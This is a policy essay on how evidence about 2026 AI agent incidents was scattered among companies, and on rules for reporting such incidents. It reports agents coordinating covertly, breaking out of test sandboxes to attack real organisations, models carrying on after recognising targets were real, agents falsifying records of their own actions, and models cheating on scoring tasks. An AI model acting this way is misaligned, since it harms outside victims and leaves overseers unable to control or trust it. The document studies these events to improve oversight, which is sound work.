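OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had the other half of the evidence. Its agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and found a way to leave one another messages. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, later examined the messages with help from another group, Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Anyone who had read those messages would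 have known both the attacker and the target.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Neither company knew that it was talking to the other party in the case.

They made the connection three days later, partly by luck. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity by test agents on OpenAI's own systems. The activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but it led OpenAI's staff to investigate. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they told Hugging Face the same day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced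 its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out.

This is the clearest case of dispersed evidence among the 2026 incidents. Each company had a detailed record that lacked what the other knew, and comparing the two records settled the matter within hours. The comparison was easy because it required checking whether stolen credentials matched, not judging whether a source was honest. Hugging Face also helped by publishing its account before it knew who was responsible, so OpenAI's staff already knew that Hugging Face was looking for an intruder when they found the credentials.

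### Alerts inside OpenAI

In the weeks before the attack, several people at OpenAI saw signs of what the agents were doing. Around 26 May an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

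The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it to fix the known weaknesses, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

Each of these observations was a safety signal, meaning evidence about whether an AI system was dangerous. OpenAI wrote that in early July the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But its responders had identified the message board on 27 June, and another team had seen one a month before that. This is stovepiping in the first sense, inside a single company. Similarly, FBI employees on loan to the CIA had opened cables that their own headquarters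 never saw.

The missing information probably mattered. The people who repaired the security fault had seen only the failed service. If they had also known that agents had been cooperating for weeks to get around their restrictions, they would have had more reason to expect another attempt, and perhaps to keep the tests switched off.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warnings that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a smaller problem here than with the Phoenix memo, because people at OpenAI noticed the behaviour at the time and one group made a decision about it on 27 June. That decision was wrong, but the staff on call may not have known what the other team had seen in May.

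OpenAI said that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, so recognising it can take several specialist teams. It has promised to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can stop a test. Under its new rules, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That would reverse the default of 27 June, when the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

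OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not check this claim, though OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. OpenAI limited METR's examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR's remit excluded the earlier incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. So there is independent evidence on how the agents behaved, but the account of which staff knew about them, and when, comes from OpenAI.

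METR disclosed its other constraints. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable". In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, though always on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. According to METR, the report notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions.

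METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. It depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR acknowledged that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions but stood by its conclusions.

### Transcripts nobody had read

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day. By the next day they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. On Monday 27 July they notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had provided the test environment. Anthropic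 published its account on 30 July.

In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The models treated real companies as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials from a company's systems and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

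Anthropic had enough evidence of its own to discover this. In all four runs against that company, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In another incident, a model planned to publish a malicious software package. It noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real. Anyone reading the transcripts from either incident would have understood the problem at once.

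The victims knew much less. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The public registry hosting the software package had automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The registry's operators knew they had hosted a malicious package but didn't know where it came from until Anthropic told them.

Irregular offered a defence of sorts for not noticing in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It wrote that such events occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring software is little help because hacking tests are full of suspicious activity by design. Anthropic's figures support the claim that such events are rare, since the three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

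Anthropic found the incidents within two days of starting to look, which suggests that the search was manageable once somebody knew what to look for. Before 21 July, nobody seems to have been looking for agents that had reached the real internet by mistake.

Even then the search was incomplete, because Anthropic did not discover until August that an early version of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, had accessed outside systems in January. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find all four cases. At that scale, other AI systems have to do most of the reading, so their mistakes affect which transcripts a person sees.

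### One evaluator and four developers

Irregular, an Israeli company, builds test environments for AI developers. ComplexDiscovery reported that Irregular had provided the environments in the Anthropic and Meta incidents and in a separate OpenAI case, which OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. Google's three incidents in May also took place during a test by Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had already reported in early August that models from three developers had compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them.

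Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, although some press reports have linked it to the attack. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also placed Irregular at the centre of that breach. But OpenAI's technical report describes an internal test in OpenAI's own research environment. Dubach's blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also notes that OpenAI called the Irregular incident separate.

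The developers learned of the problem one after another. Hugging Face, a victim, chose to publish a notice, which helped OpenAI recognise its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular informed all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The information passed through five or more competing or commercially connected companies in about two weeks. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, Google might not have known in July what its model had done in May.

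Irregular could in principle have seen the pattern first, because it worked with all the developers, while each developer had only its own transcripts. One of Irregular's test scenarios used a made-up company name that matched a real website, and models from different developers attacked that site. A developer might have dismissed one strange run, but the same real website appearing in several customers' tests would have been hard to dismiss. By Anthropic's account, neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until July, so Irregular apparently never made the comparison.

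After July, Irregular knew how many of its customers had been affected but did not publish the number, and its post gave no dates. Irregular attributed all the disclosures to "the same underlying issue" from a single test scenario, and said they were therefore not materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also complained that no outside reader could test anything in the post.

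Irregular said it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had commented by then. Irregular had told Google about its three incidents at the end of July, but Google had still not commented, so a reader of the post would naturally have concluded that three developers were affected, when at least four were. Irregular may have felt unable to expose a customer that had decided not to speak. That is an ordinary commercial obligation, but the only company able to give the full count depended on those developers for its income.

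### Known for weeks before others were told

Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Its model, Gemini, had guessed a password at one company and, at two others, used login details it found online. Google told The Guardian, whose report The Irish Times republished, that it had not thought public disclosure necessary because the model had done no damage. It also said it had made sure the three companies knew, and that the model had stopped in all three cases. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* (2026) adds that Google notified the authorities.

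If that is right, the people who most urgently needed the information had it, and the other developers had already heard about the fault from Irregular. About seven weeks of public silence therefore probably harmed no victim, but it misled anyone trying to judge how common such events were. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, observed that Google had been one of the only AI developers without a disclosed lapse. Between July and September, an outsider comparing the developers could have inferred from this that Google's testing was safer.

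The delay over Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out in August, but the Australian government, which ran the portal, was not told until 10 September, 84 days after the event. At first OpenAI had evidence it had not noticed, like Anthropic's unread transcripts. It then knew about the access for 10 to 40 days before the government did, depending on when in August it found out.

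Only the government could examine the portal's own logs and close whatever opening the agents had used. OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its findings on the day it made them. A likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face already knew of an intrusion and had announced it, so OpenAI needed its help to understand what had happened.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem that summer and reported it much faster. It found that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, and it published a technical report on 4 August, a week after the last run. According to The Record, the institute used the report to name the models, describe each kind of incident, say when staff had detected them and promise an independent review. A spokesperson said that no harm had occurred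 and that the institute had notified the people and platforms affected.

The institute had some advantages. It had only 122 runs to review, compared with Anthropic's 141,006, and the runs began four days after OpenAI's announcement, when every tester had reason to watch for this behaviour. It also had no model to sell, although its reputation as a competent tester was at stake. Its rate of about 8 per cent is not comparable with Anthropic's much lower rate, because the institute counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations.

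Anthropic published six days after finding its first three incidents, and OpenAI published one day after linking its agents to Hugging Face. The institute was no faster at publishing what it had found. It did better mainly because it noticed the behaviour within days, while Anthropic's earliest known case went unnoticed for at least six months.

### How many incidents there were

Published counts vary with how people define an incident. The events Anthropic disclosed on 30 July would be one underlying issue by Irregular's count. Anthropic reported three incidents in six runs, and one of those incidents reached 15 separate systems. An incident monitor run by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has at least two entries for the same events: *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach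 Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

The monitor has no product to protect, but AI software writes its summaries. Anyone who added up its entries would count these three break-ins as two incidents. Analysts made a similar error with Iraqi sources when they mistook several reports of one man's story for the accounts of several witnesses.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has compiled a larger list, with 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. The list covers much more than break-ins, so its total cannot be compared directly with the other figures. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of these cases and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones,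 with the right to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR does this kind of work itself and would gain influence if developers agreed, but its argument is sound because nobody outside a developer can count incidents that the developer has missed or not disclosed.

The same gap affects any estimate of how long disclosure takes. In a hypothetical example, ten incidents happen in January. Developers disclose six of them after one month each, and the other four are still undisclosed at the end of the year. The average delay for the known cases is one month, even though four of the ten incidents have gone undisclosed for at least eleven. Google's incidents would have been missing from such an average until 18 September, and others may still be missing, because anyone with no duty to report such events can keep them private.

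## Reporting rules for AI safety incidents

No general American law required Google to disclose its three incidents, which it kept from the public until September 2026. An explainer that month from the broadcaster CNA noted that a developer who finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it. The duty arises only if the event also breaches personal data, harms consumers, matters to investors or falls under an industry-specific rule.

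Some narrower rules exist. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers the most powerful general models, and a code of practice sets out how developers can comply with it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. The largest developers also have an agreement among themselves, run by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

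| Rules | What to report | To whom | How fast | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents": mainly death, injury or catastrophe, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use |
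| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The date, why the incident qualifies and a short description |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Serious incidents": death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious security breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The chain of events, the root cause and any related data on near misses, with later updates |
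| US practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Control incidents and near misses | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA, and the public where appropriate | Public details as early as feasible | Timelines and transcripts for affected parties; for the agencies, what the agent did and why |
| Developers' agreement (voluntary) | Vulnerabilities, threats to models and dangerous capabilities | One another | Continuously | Not public |

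### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. Most incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 were near misses by this definition or did limited damage, but mandatory reporting rules mostly apply only to serious harm.

California officials said OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face to the state, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out much of the state's list of reportable incidents. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but European rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

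The earlier signs inside OpenAI, such as the improvised message boards of May and June, would have been even less likely to qualify for reporting. They most resemble the cables about Mihdhar's visa, because they could have prompted someone to act before the damage. An authority that is told only about disasters that have already happened would not have received them.

The October practices do cover such signs. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator set. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example that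 fits the category. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When it could not load the copy, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and its systems were not compromised, so a rule about hacking or injury would not have applied.

The definition of a control incident may cause trouble because it excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent with planted instructions. That distinction makes sense at the end of an investigation, but Hugging Face could not have applied it on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. A receiving body would need to accept reports of incidents whose cause was still unknown.

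Deadlines also do little about evidence that nobody has noticed. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this 72 days later, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and told the police in early October. A 15-day limit that starts at discovery would not have begun until those 72 days had passed. Only better monitoring could have shortened that delay. The October practices accordingly call for developers to watch agents' reasoning and network traffic and to plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent strays outside its limits.

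### Many recipients

No single body receives every report. If an agent escapes from a test in 2027 and causes serious harm in several places, its developer may have to report to California, New York and the EU's AI Office. It may also have to report to CISA if the event counts as a cybersecurity incident. The developer could volunteer further details to NIST and the NSA. California may pass its reports to the federal government but does not have to.

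The White House added another reporting channel in October, when its new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the force asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The force wants reports of breaches and attacks by outsiders as well as control incidents, so its collection could become the broadest in the country. But no general federal law requires developers to make these reports.

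The incidents that several developers had in Irregular's test environments are a fair test of these arrangements. Under the October practices, NIST and the NSA could have compared the reports and asked about the evaluator the developers shared, if every developer had noticed its incidents and reported them voluntarily. California's office would probably have received no reports, because nobody was hurt.

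The developers' own information-sharing agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for AI safety. An agent that gets out of a badly configured test does not clearly fall under any of these, and it is unclear how much the members use the agreement.

The Forum keeps this sharing apart from official reporting. In its slides for a May 2026 workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it says that it has no part in mandatory reports and advises against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. The advice is sensible if a company would otherwise keep quiet, but developers could then recognise a pattern together without any public authority learning of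 it.

### Authority to act

A regulator that spots a pattern also needs the power to act on it. The EU's AI Office comes closest, since it receives serious-incident reports and can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. In the United States, NIST and the NSA can study what developers send them under the October practices, but the practices give them no power to stop a test.

California may go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that, if enacted, would widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

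Congress had several bills before it and had passed none by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Reporting | Power to act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Safety incidents at the largest developers | Independent audits | Introduced 23 July; in the House Energy and Commerce Committee; under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | To the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days | The department could order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced 23 July; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
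| AI Incident Reporting Act | To the Commerce Department within seven days | Commerce would tell congressional leaders of the gravest cases within 48 hours | Introduced |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Major incidents to Commerce; outside evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model | Private draft |

Republican Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan, had hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill. The original would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on incident reporting and other subjects. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would expand incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on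 1 December that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give an agency the strongest powers, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack that prompted the bill began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

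The AI Incident Reporting Act would capture warnings better, because its list of reportable incidents includes a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, even if they fail. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* adds that developers could file an initial report and complete it later. But the bill would mostly keep people informed, which does not ensure that they act. In the summer of 2001, George Tenet was well informed about Moussaoui, but no action followed.

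GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and checking that developers fix what went wrong. Someone would still need the authority to conduct these investigations. A permanent agency could compare cases across companies, as the 9/11 Commission did across departments, and could investigate a developer without being invited. In November, House members formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of incidents through its contacts in industry and government. The caucus may help Congress react quickly, but relying on contacts is much weaker than having a right to see developers' logs.

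### One model, three estimates

A report can reach the right official and still mislead if it gives a result without the doubts about it. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR did not call any of the three estimates robust.

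A hypothetical example shows why the counting matters. In ten attempts at one task, a model succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times, and exploits a flaw in the scoring four times.

| How the four cheated attempts count | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Left out | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| As successes | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The same ten attempts can put this task beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it, or comfortably within it, depending on how attempts with cheating are counted. If the model cheats on many of the longer tasks, this choice can change the horizon substantially.

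In eight-hour working days, the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are about one and a half days, nine days and nearly seven weeks. An official who received only the lowest might conclude that the model could not manage a long project, although it may have cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. One who received only the highest might expect it to do seven weeks of a skilled person's work, when part of that score came from cheating. If a law applied to models with a horizon above 40 hours, it would cover this model under two of the three estimates.

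A single figure would also hide the cheating, which may matter more for safety than the horizon does. A model that exploits a faulty test may exploit other faults in its environment, as the agents at OpenAI did.

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq had the same defect, because it called Curveball "credible" without explaining what that meant. In this case, one sentence could fix the defect by stating that the estimates range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how cheated attempts are counted, and that the evaluator considers none of them robust. Disclosing this does not endanger anyone, unlike disclosing the truth about Curveball.

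The incident rules would not normally require anyone to report an estimate of ability, because it is not an incident. But incident reports have the same weakness. California requires only a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, so a company can comply without mentioning that its investigators disagreed or had read only a fraction of the transcripts. The October practices are better because, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise having people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, proposes that every report separate what the agent did from what researchers think it intended. A similar rule could have helped the analysts who interpreted a wall across Curveball's route as an Iraqi trick.

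### What aviation does with near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the instructions for the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

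The FAA responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report such mistakes. Many did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. A pilot who has descended too early sends NASA an account. Analysts read it and may phone the pilot for more detail. They then return the part of the form with the pilot's name and keep only the anonymous account. If the fault could recur, they alert the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer.

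The protection does not cover reports of crimes or accidents. For other violations, the FAA waives the fine or suspension if the pilot acted inadvertently, reported within ten days and has had no recent violation. It can still act against a pilot who does not meet those conditions if it learns of the event some other way.

NASA cannot order changes, but the FAA can, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, investigates accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which drew on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as one of the main decisions in designing a reporting system. Aviation uses both. The October practices give NIST a role in AI somewhat like NASA's in aviation, but the United States has no AI equivalent of the FAA or the safety board.

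AI developers who report incidents have more to lose than pilots, who risk their licence. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor might learn from a candid report exactly what a company knew and when. The National Law Review article already advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that after-action reports stay legally protected. If all companies do this, the most useful documents will be the hardest to obtain.

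GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes a similar proposal. Experience in aviation suggests this can work if the protection covers the report and not the conduct, so that a victim could still sue on evidence from elsewhere. A company that hid an incident for months should get no protection. The fear of liability is a good reason to design the reports carefully, but it is a weak argument for having none, since in July Anthropic, Google and Irregular all learned something from another company's disclosure.

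Details in a report could also help attackers or rivals, for example by describing an unrepaired flaw or revealing how a developer trains its models. The Eurasia Review article proposes giving the technical account to regulators and affected operators in confidence and publishing a summary. Intelligence agencies do much the same when they separate a report's content from its source. But NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, while only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A description of the test may identify the company, so for AI, confidential handling is a more realistic promise than anonymity.

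Near misses could bury the serious cases, as thousands of vague threats did in 2001, but the numbers are small at present. The TechRadar article, by a founder of a security company, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at more than 80. Even 80 in four months would be only 240 a year, while NASA's system receives roughly 100,000 reports annually. The total would be far higher if developers reported every command that a sandbox blocked, so the definition has to exclude routine failures. A common report format would also help, because analysts could group reports on hundreds of agents in one attack as a single event instead of reading each report separately.

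NASA's figures cannot show how often pilots make mistakes, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported. Voluntary AI reports would have the same limitation. A rise in their number might mean that agents had become more dangerous, that monitoring had improved, or that companies had become more honest. Analysts made a similar mistake in Iraq when they took more sightings of tanker trucks as a sign of more activity, although satellites may only have been photographing the sites more often.

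### Secret projects and the intelligence director

All these rules are harder to apply when the government runs the agents. Suppose a defence agency tests a commercial model on a classified network and finds that the model switches off its own logging. The developer's engineers may be best able to explain this, and they may have seen it before. But they might lack clearances, or the agency might decide they had no need to know. The developer could also be keeping a similar case confidential. Each would have half the evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, and would face a legal barrier to sharing it.

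The agency would have reason to be cautious, as the leaks of 2010 and 2023 showed. It could still report the model's behaviour, such as disabling its logs under particular conditions, and leave out the mission. That works if someone is assigned to write the shorter version and each developer has a cleared person who can receive it.

Jay Clayton is well placed to arrange this because he leads the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence and can ask the developers for reports of their incidents as chairman of the Super Intelligence Force. No other official has such a clear role with both groups. But his authority over the Defense Department's agencies is limited, and the rules that require intelligence agencies to reveal the existence of their reports do not obviously cover the logs of an AI test.

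The roles of Michael and the NSA raise the same problem that aviation solved by turning to NASA. Both belong to the Defense Department, which may want to use the same models, and the NSA's work includes getting into foreign computer systems. A developer reporting that its agent had found a new flaw in a common program might reasonably wonder whether the NSA would have the flaw repaired or keep it for its own use. Sending near misses first to a civilian body with no operations of its own would reduce that suspicion, but it would add a step before the information reached the military.

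### Where the comparison with intelligence fails

A developer owns the model, the test and the logs, whereas Iraq was trying to keep American analysts from learning the truth. The developer can also rerun the model under the same conditions and change one detail at a time, which nobody could do with the meeting in Kuala Lumpur. This is a large advantage, but a model may behave differently on a second run, and an agent may have falsified its records, as some agents at OpenAI did.

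AI companies and spy agencies also have different reasons for secrecy. A CIA officer who left out a source's name might be saving the source's life. An AI company that leaves out a transcript may be protecting customers' data or preventing others from exploiting an unrepaired flaw, but it may also be protecting its market share. Officials should therefore be more willing to overrule an AI developer's objection to sharing information than a spy agency's.

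The CIA and the FBI also worked for the same president, who could in principle order them to cooperate. AI developers compete with one another, operate under several governments and answer to shareholders. The 9/11 Commission's main remedy, appointing someone to take charge of a case, is much harder when the evidence belongs to four companies and a contractor. That is a reason to write more of the developers' duty to report into law than was necessary for the intelligence agencies.

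AI incidents also recur far more often than attacks like those of September 2001, so investigators can count them, compare designs and see whether a repair works, as they do in aviation. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, aviation's safety record comes from studying past accidents, but AI differs from aviation in important respects. An aircraft does a fairly fixed job, while the same AI model may write code and fill in visa forms, so a list of past failures will cover less of what could go wrong next.

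The 9/11 Commission investigated after the attacks, so it could start with the hijackers and trace back to the intelligence cables about them. Nobody can do that yet with the AI incidents of 2026, some of which may be early signs of a serious loss of control, while others may turn out to be faults in test equipment that engineers soon fix. A reporting system has to keep records of both, because investigators cannot yet tell which ones they will need.
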